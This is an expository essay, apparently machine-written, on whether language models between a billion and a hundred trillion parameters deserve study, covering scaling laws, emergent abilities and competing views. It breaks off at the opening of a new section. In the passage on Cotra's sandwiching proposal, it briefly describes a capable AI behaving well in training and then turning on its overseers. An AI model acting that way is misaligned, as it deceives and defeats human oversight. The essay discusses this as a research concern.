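# Is the size range between billion-parameter models and hypothetical general AI systems worth studying?

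## Model size, scaling laws and the range in question

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and by repeatedly picking a likely piece it can write answers, essays or code. Since about 2018, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger. In 2020 the largest had up to 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while people who speculated about general AI (systems able to do most of the intellectual work that humans do) often imagined something hundreds of times larger. The range in question runs from about a billion (10^9) to about a hundred trillion (10^14) parameters. Models in this range may have distinct abilities worth studying, or progress across it may be so smooth that someone who understands the small models can skip studying the intermediate ones.

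### What "size" counts

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. Training then runs the model over a large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual tokens more probable.

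The usual measure of a language model's success is its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token on average. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach zero on human writing because people do not write predictably enough. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven, as if the model were guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

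Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it as about 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4N. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

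All of this assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The size of such a model can mean its total parameters, which determine how much memory it occupies, or its active parameters (those it uses for any one token), which determine how much arithmetic each token requires. The N in 6ND has to be the active count. A model with a trillion total and fifty billion active parameters has twenty times as many parameters as a fifty-billion-parameter dense model, but uses the same number for each token.

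The ambiguity is nearly as old as GPT-3. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, mention two mixture-of-experts models from 2021, the Switch transformer with 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM with 1.2 trillion. By total count, then, researchers had passed the trillion mark within about a year of GPT-3, though with much less computation per token than a dense model of that size would need. (Models with trillions of parameters have since become a normal part of the field.)

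### GPT-3 and the gap above it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained each on the same 300 billion tokens, so the series shows the effect of increasing size while the quantity of data stays fixed. The largest was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it could also perform tasks with few or no examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not. Across the eight models, average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says that several participants expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

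Many people used the human brain as a reference point for how much larger general AI systems might be. AI Impacts' reference page *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons and 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 1,000 to 1,800 times the size of GPT-3. Lex Fridman, in the short video *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, used the rounder figure of 100 trillion synapses and asked what it would cost to train a language model that big. A later, openly whimsical forum post, *GPT-175bee*, proposed a unit called the "beepower", equal to one billion parameters, because a bee has about a billion synapses in its forebrain. On that scale, the intermediate range runs from about the synapse count of a bee's forebrain to nearly that of a human brain.

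Synapses and parameters are only loosely comparable, since nobody has shown that they perform the same function. Estimates of how large a general system would need to be also varied widely, but 10^14 parameters became the conventional upper end of the range.

The question of intermediate sizes came up in a comment thread on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. gwern (2020), a pseudonymous essayist, had started the thread on 29 October 2020 with a link to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), an OpenAI paper that found the same smooth improvement with size in images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems. One commenter remarked that we have no direct experience of any verbal intelligence between GPT-3 and a human, and that this makes us bad at thinking about it. In people, fluent language and purposeful action have always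 come together, so people who try to imagine a model almost as good as a human at predicting text tend to picture a human in a box. The commenter suggested that such a model might actually be very articulate, with a good short-term memory, and still be incapable of long-term planning.

The other party to the exchange was less sure that text prediction and planning would stay separate. They thought planning might arrive along with text prediction, or developers might retrain the text predictor as an agent (a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal) without much trouble. Neither party had an example. Another forum writer of the GPT-3 period wondered whether models pass through stages as they get larger, as children do in theories of development, so that a model's parameter count would roughly indicate which skills to expect.

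### The power law of 2020

What gave this speculation some footing was a regularity in the loss. Kaplan and colleagues, working at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. (They left out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and the position of each token, which gave a cleaner trend.) When neither data nor training time was holding a model back, its loss followed a simple formula:

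L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

This is a power law, so multiplying the size by a given factor shrinks the loss by the same proportion at any starting size. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues called such a fitted formula a scaling law, and found similar ones for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for training compute (0.050). Changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. They saw no sign that the curve was bending across six orders of magnitude in model size.

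It has to bend somewhere. Taken literally, the formula gives a loss of about 1 nat at 10^14 parameters and keeps falling towards zero after that, which the unpredictability of human writing rules out. (That N_c lies so close to the synapse count is an accident. Its value depends on how one cuts text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it.)

Kaplan and colleagues also found that their scaling laws contradicted each other. They calculated that the most efficient way to use extra compute was to enlarge the model a lot and the data only a little. At a large enough scale, the compute law then predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. The two curves cross at roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction. They concluded that their laws must fail at or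 before this point, and conjectured that a model there might already have extracted all the reliable information in text. The first well-known scaling laws for language models were therefore expected to fail in the middle of the intermediate range, at sizes where nobody had yet trained a dense model.

### A formula with data and a floor

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind traced part of the trouble to the advice about data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as many tokens. But Kaplan and colleagues had trained every model with the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. They judged shorter runs by results from partway through this long schedule, which made those runs look worse than if they had been planned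 to be short. Most of their models were also tiny, many below 100 million parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. This works out to around 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

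To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on roughly a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

They also summarised their runs in a formula that takes both quantities into account:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

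E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It reflects the unpredictability of the text itself, and developers cannot lower it. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss. For a model of GPT-3's dimensions, they come to about 0.06 nats for size and 0.25 for data. These figures are rough because OpenAI used a different mix of text, but they suggest that GPT-3 was limited much more by its training data than by its parameter count.

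The constants later turned out to be somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt by Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted the same formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and B = 2085.43, with exponents of 0.3478 for parameters and 0.3658 for data. They found that the original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at typical sizes. They also found that the original fitting program had stopped too early because of a badly chosen setting, which Hoffmann's team confirmed.

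The 2022 paper's formula implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although its other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. The correction helps explain this discrepancy, since the refitted formula also gives about 20. The correction changed the formula's constants but not the practical advice.

### The loss across the intermediate range

The formula predicts performance at each model size, and the 6ND rule estimates the training compute. The table assumes a dense model and 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so each tenfold increase in size requires a hundred times the compute.

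| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Reducible part | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.58 | 0.89 | 2.53 |
| 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 2.13 |
| 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 | 1.96 |
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.11 | 1.88 |
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 1.72 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

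With the 2022 constants, each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the reducible loss roughly in half. A trillion-parameter model therefore has about one-eighth of the reducible loss of a billion-parameter model (about 9 per cent with the refit). Uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens at a billion parameters to 6 at a trillion. A hundred trillion parameters would reduce that only to 5.6, and would require ten thousand times the compute of the trillion-parameter model, or nearly four million times what GPT-3 took. Most of that last gain would come from additional training data. If data were unlimited, moving from 10^12 to 10^14 parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.03 nats.

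The lower rows are somewhat doubtful. The largest model used in the fit had 16 billion parameters, so the trillion-parameter row extrapolates by a factor of about 60 and the last row by a factor of 6,000. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and no further tests at intermediate scales, and they noticed a slight curvature that a pure power law doesn't capture. Their methods also give increasingly different results for the largest models. For a ten-trillion-parameter model, one method gives a recommended 216 trillion training tokens and another more than 1,400 trillion.

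The lowest achievable loss is uncertain too. The 2022 constants give a trillion-parameter model a loss of 1.80 nats, which is below 1.82, the refit's estimate of the best any predictor could do. Differences of this size determine whether much or little remains to be gained above a trillion parameters.

Real models do not have to follow the table either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times has reason to train a smaller one on far more text, because each use then costs less, and many developers have done so. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore be quite different.

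### Why the loss leaves abilities open

There is little reason to think that equal reductions in loss produce equal gains in ability. A trillion-parameter model may therefore not have most of the abilities of a hundred-trillion-parameter model, even if it has already achieved most of the reduction in loss.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent while a larger one gives it 99 per cent. Only the larger model is useful for doing sums. Its loss is 4.6 nats lower on those tokens, but less than 0.005 nats lower on average over all text. The 0.08 nats between the last two rows of the table could consist of about eighteen changes of that kind. It could also consist entirely of slightly better guesses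 about common words, which a user would not notice.

Given the sizes and training data of Gopher and Chinchilla, the 2022 formula predicts losses only 0.06 nats apart, and the refit about 0.03. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0 per cent for Gopher to 67.6 for Chinchilla. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tests, the average rose from 54.4 to 65.1 per cent. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher, however, in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The two models also differed a little in their training algorithm and mix of text, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement. But the table's loss difference between a trillion and a hundred trillion parameters is larger than 0.06 nats.

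Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth improvement in the loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. They compared it to economic growth, where a steady aggregate curve doesn't show which technologies lie behind it. They also suggested that the remaining distance to the floor is what matters when the loss is near it, so even a small further drop might mean a large practical gain. Neither remark shows that new abilities appear in the intermediate range. The loss curve would be smooth whether abilities arrived abruptly at different sizes and averaged out or each improved gradually, so only tests of the abilities themselves can tell these cases apart.

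## Three views on whether the range is worth studying

Few authors have asked directly whether the sizes between GPT-3 and a general system deserve study, so one has to infer the debate from writing on related questions, such as whether larger models bring surprises and whether they are worth their cost. Some researchers hold that models in this range have distinct abilities, which people will find only by building and testing the models. Others think progress is smooth and an intermediate model is just a point on a curve. Still others think size is the wrong thing to study.

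### Building models to find out what they can do

The general argument for surprises comes from physics. In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson wrote an essay called "More Is Different", in which he argued that adding more of the same thing can produce a new kind of behaviour. Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, applied the idea to machine learning. A little uranium does nothing special, while a lot of it, packed closely enough, starts a nuclear reaction. A highway may carry 10,000 cars in fifteen minutes and need over an hour for 20,000. Steinhardt calls any such qualitative change emergence, and keeps the term "phase transition" for the sharp ones, like the uranium. (Wei and colleagues, writing later in 2022, use "emergent ability" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have.)

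Much of his case is historical. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949, and he connects the delay to the price of storage, which fell from over $100,000 a gigabyte in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990. Neural networks lost to simpler algorithms while data and computing power were scarce, but later far outperformed them. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to do so. His last main example is "grokking", in which a network learning small logic or arithmetic problems memorises its training examples within 1,000 steps but gets nearly every new problem wrong until around step 100,000, when it starts getting them right.

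This is a problem for anyone who forecasts by extending trends. Steinhardt dates the four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so by his dating trends are breaking more and more often. He admits that selection and recency probably affect his list, and offers to bet on further cases. But four dates chosen by the person making the argument are weak evidence of an acceleration, and two of the four changes (storage and grokking) don't involve larger models. His most dramatic figure for language models is a jump in GPT-3's translation score from 5 to 25 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The jump came between 100 million and 400 million parameters, below the intermediate range, so it shows that jumps can happen but doesn't show that more will.

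A reader objected that all of this evidence came from the empirical approach the essay was criticising. Steinhardt replied that he only wanted to change the mixture of data and philosophical argument. He put the default in machine learning at about 95 per cent data and 5 per cent philosophical argument, and recommended something nearer to half and half, though his own mixture was 70/30. A week after the essay, Steinhardt (2022) restated its main claim in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, writing that we should expect future systems to acquire abilities that nobody designed or intended, simply because they are larger.

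The scaling laws describe a smooth fall in a model's loss as it grows, but a single ability can improve abruptly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compare the loss to a season's average weather and a single ability to the weather on one day, which is harder to predict. In the GPT-3 series, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model managed 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. Anyone who had studied only the small models would have seen almost no sign of this improvement.

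It is also hard to know what to test for. Ganguli and colleagues took a dataset on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models of increasing size to predict from a short description whether each defendant would reoffend. They stress that nobody should use a language model for this. Although no one had trained the models for the task, accuracy rose with size and reached 63 per cent at 52 billion parameters, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a purpose-built risk-scoring program. Bias also rose with size. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, though its rates of such errors were higher. The models' predictive ability grew gradually, but it could still have gone unnoticed if nobody had thought to test for it.

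Ganguli and colleagues conclude that small models are poorly suited to finding problems, since many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale. When they wrote, the largest language models that were free to download had between 6 and 20 billion parameters, 10 to 100 times fewer than industry's. They wanted shared research facilities, public or private, so that more scientists could study larger models, and noted that large physics projects get far more money. GPT-3 had cost an estimated several million dollars to train, while the Large Hadron Collider cost $5 billion to build.

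Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) gives a reason to work with intermediate models that doesn't depend on surprises. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was concerned with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Someone may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than any human, so she proposed practising on models that already surpass some people in some fields, which she called narrowly superhuman.

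Her example is health advice. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and the model could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text in the manner of whoever seemed to be writing it, so it was liable to imitate an ill-informed internet user instead. It is hard to draw out the model's knowledge, and to check that this has worked, when the people checking know less than the model. Go-playing programs beat every human, but they don't provide this kind of practice because winning or losing already gives them a perfect training signal.

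Cotra calls the method she suggests "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, such as laypeople and doctors. The laypeople then try to train the model to give advice as good as the doctors would. They can use any tools the researchers devise, but no input from the doctors, who only grade the result. If a technique keeps working across several fields and skill levels, she sees no particular reason for it to stop working when models become slightly better than the best humans.

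This is possible only while the model's medical knowledge falls between that of the laypeople and that of the doctors. Below that range, the model has no extra knowledge for the laypeople to elicit, and above it, nobody can grade its answers. A general system would already be past this range. Cotra also thinks it is much safer to encounter serious problems within the range, while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers have time to study what went wrong.

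She considers the objection that the worst problem might not appear in weak models. A very capable system might behave well only because it knew it was in training, then turn on its overseers afterwards. She concedes that her projects are not designed to catch this, but guesses that milder forms of such treachery would come first. One commenter doubted the sandwich setup, comparing the laypeople to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. Even after centuries of practice, the commenter argued, an owner who also knows the law would usually get a better contract than one who doesn't.

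Cotra's argument is about capability rather than parameter count, and she thought researchers could make progress on existing models without enlarging them. Her argument supports work on models of intermediate size only to the extent that capability increases with size.

### Points on a curve

gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first posted in May 2020, sets out the contrary expectation. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once someone has found a type of network that scales well, training larger and larger versions on varied data is enough, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will follow. A powerful network is just a weak one made bigger, in much the way that a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

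gwern had suspected that the curves were beginning to bend and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 passed that size without any noticeable change in the trend. gwern therefore read the same graphs further out, and judged by eye that models would master tests such as WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, by about ten trillion parameters.

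The essay also explains why a model should gain abilities as its loss falls. It describes a text predictor learning increasingly subtle patterns during training, with the loss measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the predictor learns which words tend to occur together, the loss falls below 3, and at around 2 its sentences begin to make sense.

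After that, the gains become tiny. Knowing whether Janelle is "he" or "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that a character in a story has died saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Humans need about 0.7 bits per character. gwern thinks most of what we call intelligence lies in the last few tenths of a bit between 2020 models and humans.

On this account, an intermediate model is one that has got further down the list than GPT-3 and less far than a person. The account doesn't tell us what comes next on the list. gwern asks what a model with 100 to 1,000 times the compute would learn, answers "I don't know", and adds that nobody else seems to know either. (gwern also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the GPT-3 figure in nats. In nats the drop is from 2.3 to 1.73, or about a quarter.)

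Gwern also doesn't expect every ability to improve gradually. Memorising sums is easier for a network than learning addition, but the network can't memorise all the arithmetic on the internet, and after enough examples the part of it that does addition may suddenly become dominant. Ganguli and colleagues largely agree with gwern that the loss falls smoothly while individual abilities may jump. They differ mainly in whether they would plan around the smooth trend or the jumps.

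People who plan around the smooth part forecast from small runs. A developer trains a series of small models by the same recipe, fits a line to their losses and extends it to the size they are considering. If the predicted loss would justify the cost, the developer trains the big model. Ganguli and colleagues describe how this turned model-building from trial and error into something more like engineering, and say that it "de-risks" large investments. A company that trusts its line can go straight from small models to the largest one it can afford, because the line already predicts the loss at the sizes in between. This is probably the best practical argument for skipping the intermediate range.

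Extrapolation works only if a line fitted to the loss also predicts the abilities the company wants. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent leaps in ability disappeared when they used measures that penalised small models less, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, takes a middle position, in which seemingly new abilities are often improvements in robustness. A smaller model could already do the task some of the time, perhaps with the right prompt, and the larger one does it reliably.

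The two sides aren't equally easy to prove wrong. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that experiments can refute the claim that error falls as a power of compute, because its predictions are exact. They argue that experiments can't refute the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge as error falls, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. This objection is fair against a general belief in surprises, but it has less force against a claim about particular sizes. If someone built models at many sizes between GPT-3 and the top of the range and found nothing new, that would count against the idea that this stretch is full of distinct abilities. The experiment would need good tests, however, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think that good measurements of cognitive abilities in algorithms are lacking.

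### Size as the wrong thing to study

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI scaling myths*, accept that the scaling curves are smooth but deny that they mean much. They argue that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, which is of almost no interest to users. Users care about new abilities, which follow no comparable pattern. Ganguli and colleagues agree, but they take the uncertainty as a reason to examine large models more closely, while Narayanan and Kapoor take it as a reason not to count on finding much. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards the view that language models learn only tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data stops helping once the data covers every task it ever will.

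They also doubted that developers would keep scaling for much longer. Companies were already using the text that was easy to get. YouTube has 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it is music, still images or game footage, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for its Llama 3 models. Cost was also preventing many applications that existing models could handle from being built, so a cheaper model was worth more to most businesses than a more capable one. Models did get smaller in 2023 and 2024. The pair expected scaling to continue for "a couple of orders of magnitude" at most and thought it might already be over. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to general AI.

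They cite as precedents processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s, and airliner speeds, which stopped rising in the 1970s. In both cases manufacturers decided that more speed wasn't worth paying for, and nothing in the trend line had indicated that they would. By December 2024 more people doubted that scaling would continue. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that month that until a month earlier most of the AI industry had believed model scaling would continue for the foreseeable future, and that three news reports in quick succession had changed the mood.

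Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, also compares language models to aircraft. While Boeing was developing the 747 in the 1960s, its main project was a supersonic airliner, and some people thought commercial space travel would soon follow. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving Atlantic crossing times was not worth the cost and the noise. Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, wonders whether language models will follow the same pattern. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training the leading models grows about fivefold each year. The group also estimates that the compute needed for any given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so that after two years the same performance takes about an eighth of the compute.

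Raffel gives everyday examples, which he presents as anecdotes. The programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, a recent model from Anthropic, to fix a simple user interface bug. Fable built an elaborate system to run the program and take screenshots of it, and eventually changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. He also cites reports that free models running on modest home computers are now useful coding assistants, approaching the best commercial models of late 2025. These examples show that many jobs don't need the largest model, but they leave open what the largest models can do that smaller ones can't. Raffel grants that recent progress makes superhuman performance on most computer-based tasks look possible.

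Raffel asks "how big is big enough?" and suspects the answer is "quite a lot smaller than current frontier models". Answering this question about intermediate sizes requires comparing models across the range on the work people want done. He would have developers stop building larger models, but he gives researchers a reason to study those smaller than the largest.

Another version of this view favours many small specialists over one large generalist. One forum essay collects evidence for it. Researchers at Amazon Web Services fine-tuned a model with only 350 million parameters, training it further on examples of calling software tools. It passed 77.55 per cent of the tests in the ToolBench benchmark, against 26 per cent for a version of ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia was better than general models with 70 and 340 billion parameters at rating the seriousness of programming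 faults. The essay describes a hypothetical company staffed by such specialists, with a small program that sends each request to the right one.

The same writer concedes a serious weakness. Most successful small models were trained on the outputs of large ones, a technique called distillation, and Nvidia's learned from GPT-4. Without better large models, small ones would soon stop improving. The writer therefore proposes only a shift in spending, from roughly 90 per cent on scale and 10 per cent on specialists to something like 60 and 40.

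### Patel's believer and sceptic

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote *Will scaling work?* (2023) as a dialogue between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. They argue about whether scaling will lead to general AI, and most of their points are also relevant to the intermediate range.

Skeptic first argues that there is too little data. A model reliable enough to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 FLOP, and training it efficiently would take 100,000 times more text than exists. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would suit a model of about 3 × 10^16 parameters, some 300 times the top of the intermediate range. If Skeptic is right, every model in the range falls well short of an artificial scientist.

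Believer is astonished that such a simple method works, given that most of the training text is irrelevant to what we want a model to do. Believer also argues that models can make up for the shortage of training data by producing their own. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts can learn from that success, and soon it succeeds ten times in a hundred, then ninety. Skeptic answers that nobody has shown that such training adds to a model's underlying abilities. It may only bring out abilities the model already had.

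New evidence on this part of the argument had appeared by early 2025. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Carlini (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its r1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. Carlini counts this as evidence that models can use their own outputs to improve themselves "at least one step". The result doesn't settle whether the abilities were already latent in the earlier model.

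On benchmarks, Believer points out that performance has improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used up to 10,000 times less. Skeptic replies that the tests mostly reward memory. One question in MMLU asks who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, which asks models to resolve real problems in software projects, GPT-4 scored 1.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8. Skeptic's argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now, as the coding assistants in Raffel's post show.

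Believer also argues directly for smoothness. If there were a hard limit on what these models can do, we should have met it before they acquired common sense and some early reasoning. Believer sees no reason for it to lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. GPT-4 was only about a hundred times the scale of GPT-3, and by Believer's reckoning models could grow by another factor of 10,000 before costing one per cent of the world's annual output. Believer compares this to Moore's Law, the steady shrinking of computer components. No law of physics required it to continue, but each time it seemed about to end, engineers found a way round the obstacle. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) draws the opposite lesson. Moore's Law arguably slowed after decades, so scaling laws, which are also only observations, might do the same.

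Patel thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware will together produce general AI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that Skeptic is right. We can infer little about size alone from the 70 per cent, because someone who thought that nearly all future progress would come from better algorithms could give the same number.

Carlini declines to pick a side. Around 2021 he was fairly certain that a next-word predictor would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he was wrong. Physics explains why nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers, but no such law sets a limit for language models. He still believes that something will get in the way, and admits that he has "no earthly idea" what. He asks anyone who believes in a limit to say now exactly where it is, and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it. He isn't sure who has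 to prove what. Once someone has shown a trend over six orders of magnitude and predicts that it will hold for three more, perhaps the doubter should have to explain why it won't. (From GPT-3 to the top of the intermediate range is a little under three orders of magnitude in parameters.)

### Smoothness and usefulness

People on all sides tend to conflate whether progress is smooth with whether intermediate models are useful to study. Smooth progress is in one important respect a reason to study these models, though it can sound like a reason to ignore them.

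If progress is smooth, a model with a trillion parameters resembles one with ten trillion in most respects and is only somewhat worse. Findings about the smaller model will probably hold for the larger one with some adjustment. The smaller model is also cheaper, safer and available sooner, so researchers can study it instead. Cotra's proposal relies on this, because practice in supervising today's models would help little if future models behaved quite differently. According to gwern, DeepMind reasons similarly that if human-level intelligence is only more of what a rat has, researchers should work on the rat level first because rats are easier to experiment on.

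Smoothness does remove the need to study every size, because a few models are enough to fix the line. But it also raises the question of why anyone would use a stand-in with a hundred billion parameters when one with a billion lies on the same curve and costs far less. One reason is that errors grow as we extrapolate further. If we know the exponent of a scaling law only to within 0.02, our prediction could be off by about 5 per cent over a tenfold increase in size and about 15 per cent over a thousandfold increase. Another is that small models may have too little of an ability to measure. On the three-digit sums, for example, scores below 1 per cent give a forecaster almost nothing to fit. If small models are enough to answer the question, though, the intermediate ones only add expense.

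If progress is abrupt, models in each part of the range may have capabilities that no smaller model has, and people may well be using those models. Ganguli and colleagues recount that in the two years after GPT-3, organisations in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea announced dense models of 100 to 530 billion parameters. What such models can do is worth knowing, whether or not it tells us anything about general AI.

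But if progress is abrupt, models in this range are poor guides to larger ones. If a trillion-parameter model shows no sign of a dangerous ability, that is only weak evidence that a ten-trillion-parameter model will lack it, and a safety technique that works on the smaller model may fail on the larger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports predictable scaling in only a minority of the tasks it examines, and concludes that such qualitative changes pose "fundamental obstacles" to studying large models through small ones.

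So expecting frequent surprises is a good reason to study intermediate models, but not to treat them as guides to what general AI will be like. For example, the commenter imagined in 2020 an articulate model that cannot plan. If models really did pass through that stage, it would be fascinating to study but might tell us very little about the next model, which could plan.

A model may well be a good stand-in for larger ones on some tasks, perhaps arithmetic, but not on others, perhaps persuasion. Steinhardt emphasises surprises, but he also thinks that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far. If Interconnects is right that many new abilities are old ones that have become dependable, a smaller model can stand in for a larger one even when its average score is poor, provided researchers can get it to show the ability.

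Narayanan, Kapoor and Raffel raise a different difficulty, which applies even if change across the range is smooth. If data, training methods and tools matter more than parameters, a finding about a trillion-parameter model might reflect its training rather than its size, and might not hold for another model of the same size.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six points.

- Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow? Steinhardt and Ganguli and colleagues need at least some of them to, and would lose much of their case if the jumps came from the way researchers keep score.
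- Can developers predict a larger model's abilities from smaller ones, and not only its loss? A company that skips the intermediate sizes is betting that it can, or that it doesn't need to.
- How large would a general system have to be? If a trillion parameters were enough, most of the range would lie beyond the goal. If Patel's Skeptic is right, the whole range falls short of it.
- How large have models become? Narayanan and Kapoor expected cost to push developers towards smaller ones, whereas gwern expected models with trillions of parameters.
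- What does added size give that better training does not? Raffel and the advocates of specialists think that for most purposes the answer is very little.
- Which findings carry over from one size to the next? Cotra's case for practising on today's models depends on this more than on any of the other five.

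## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the standard version of the claim that abilities appear suddenly in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then climb well above it.

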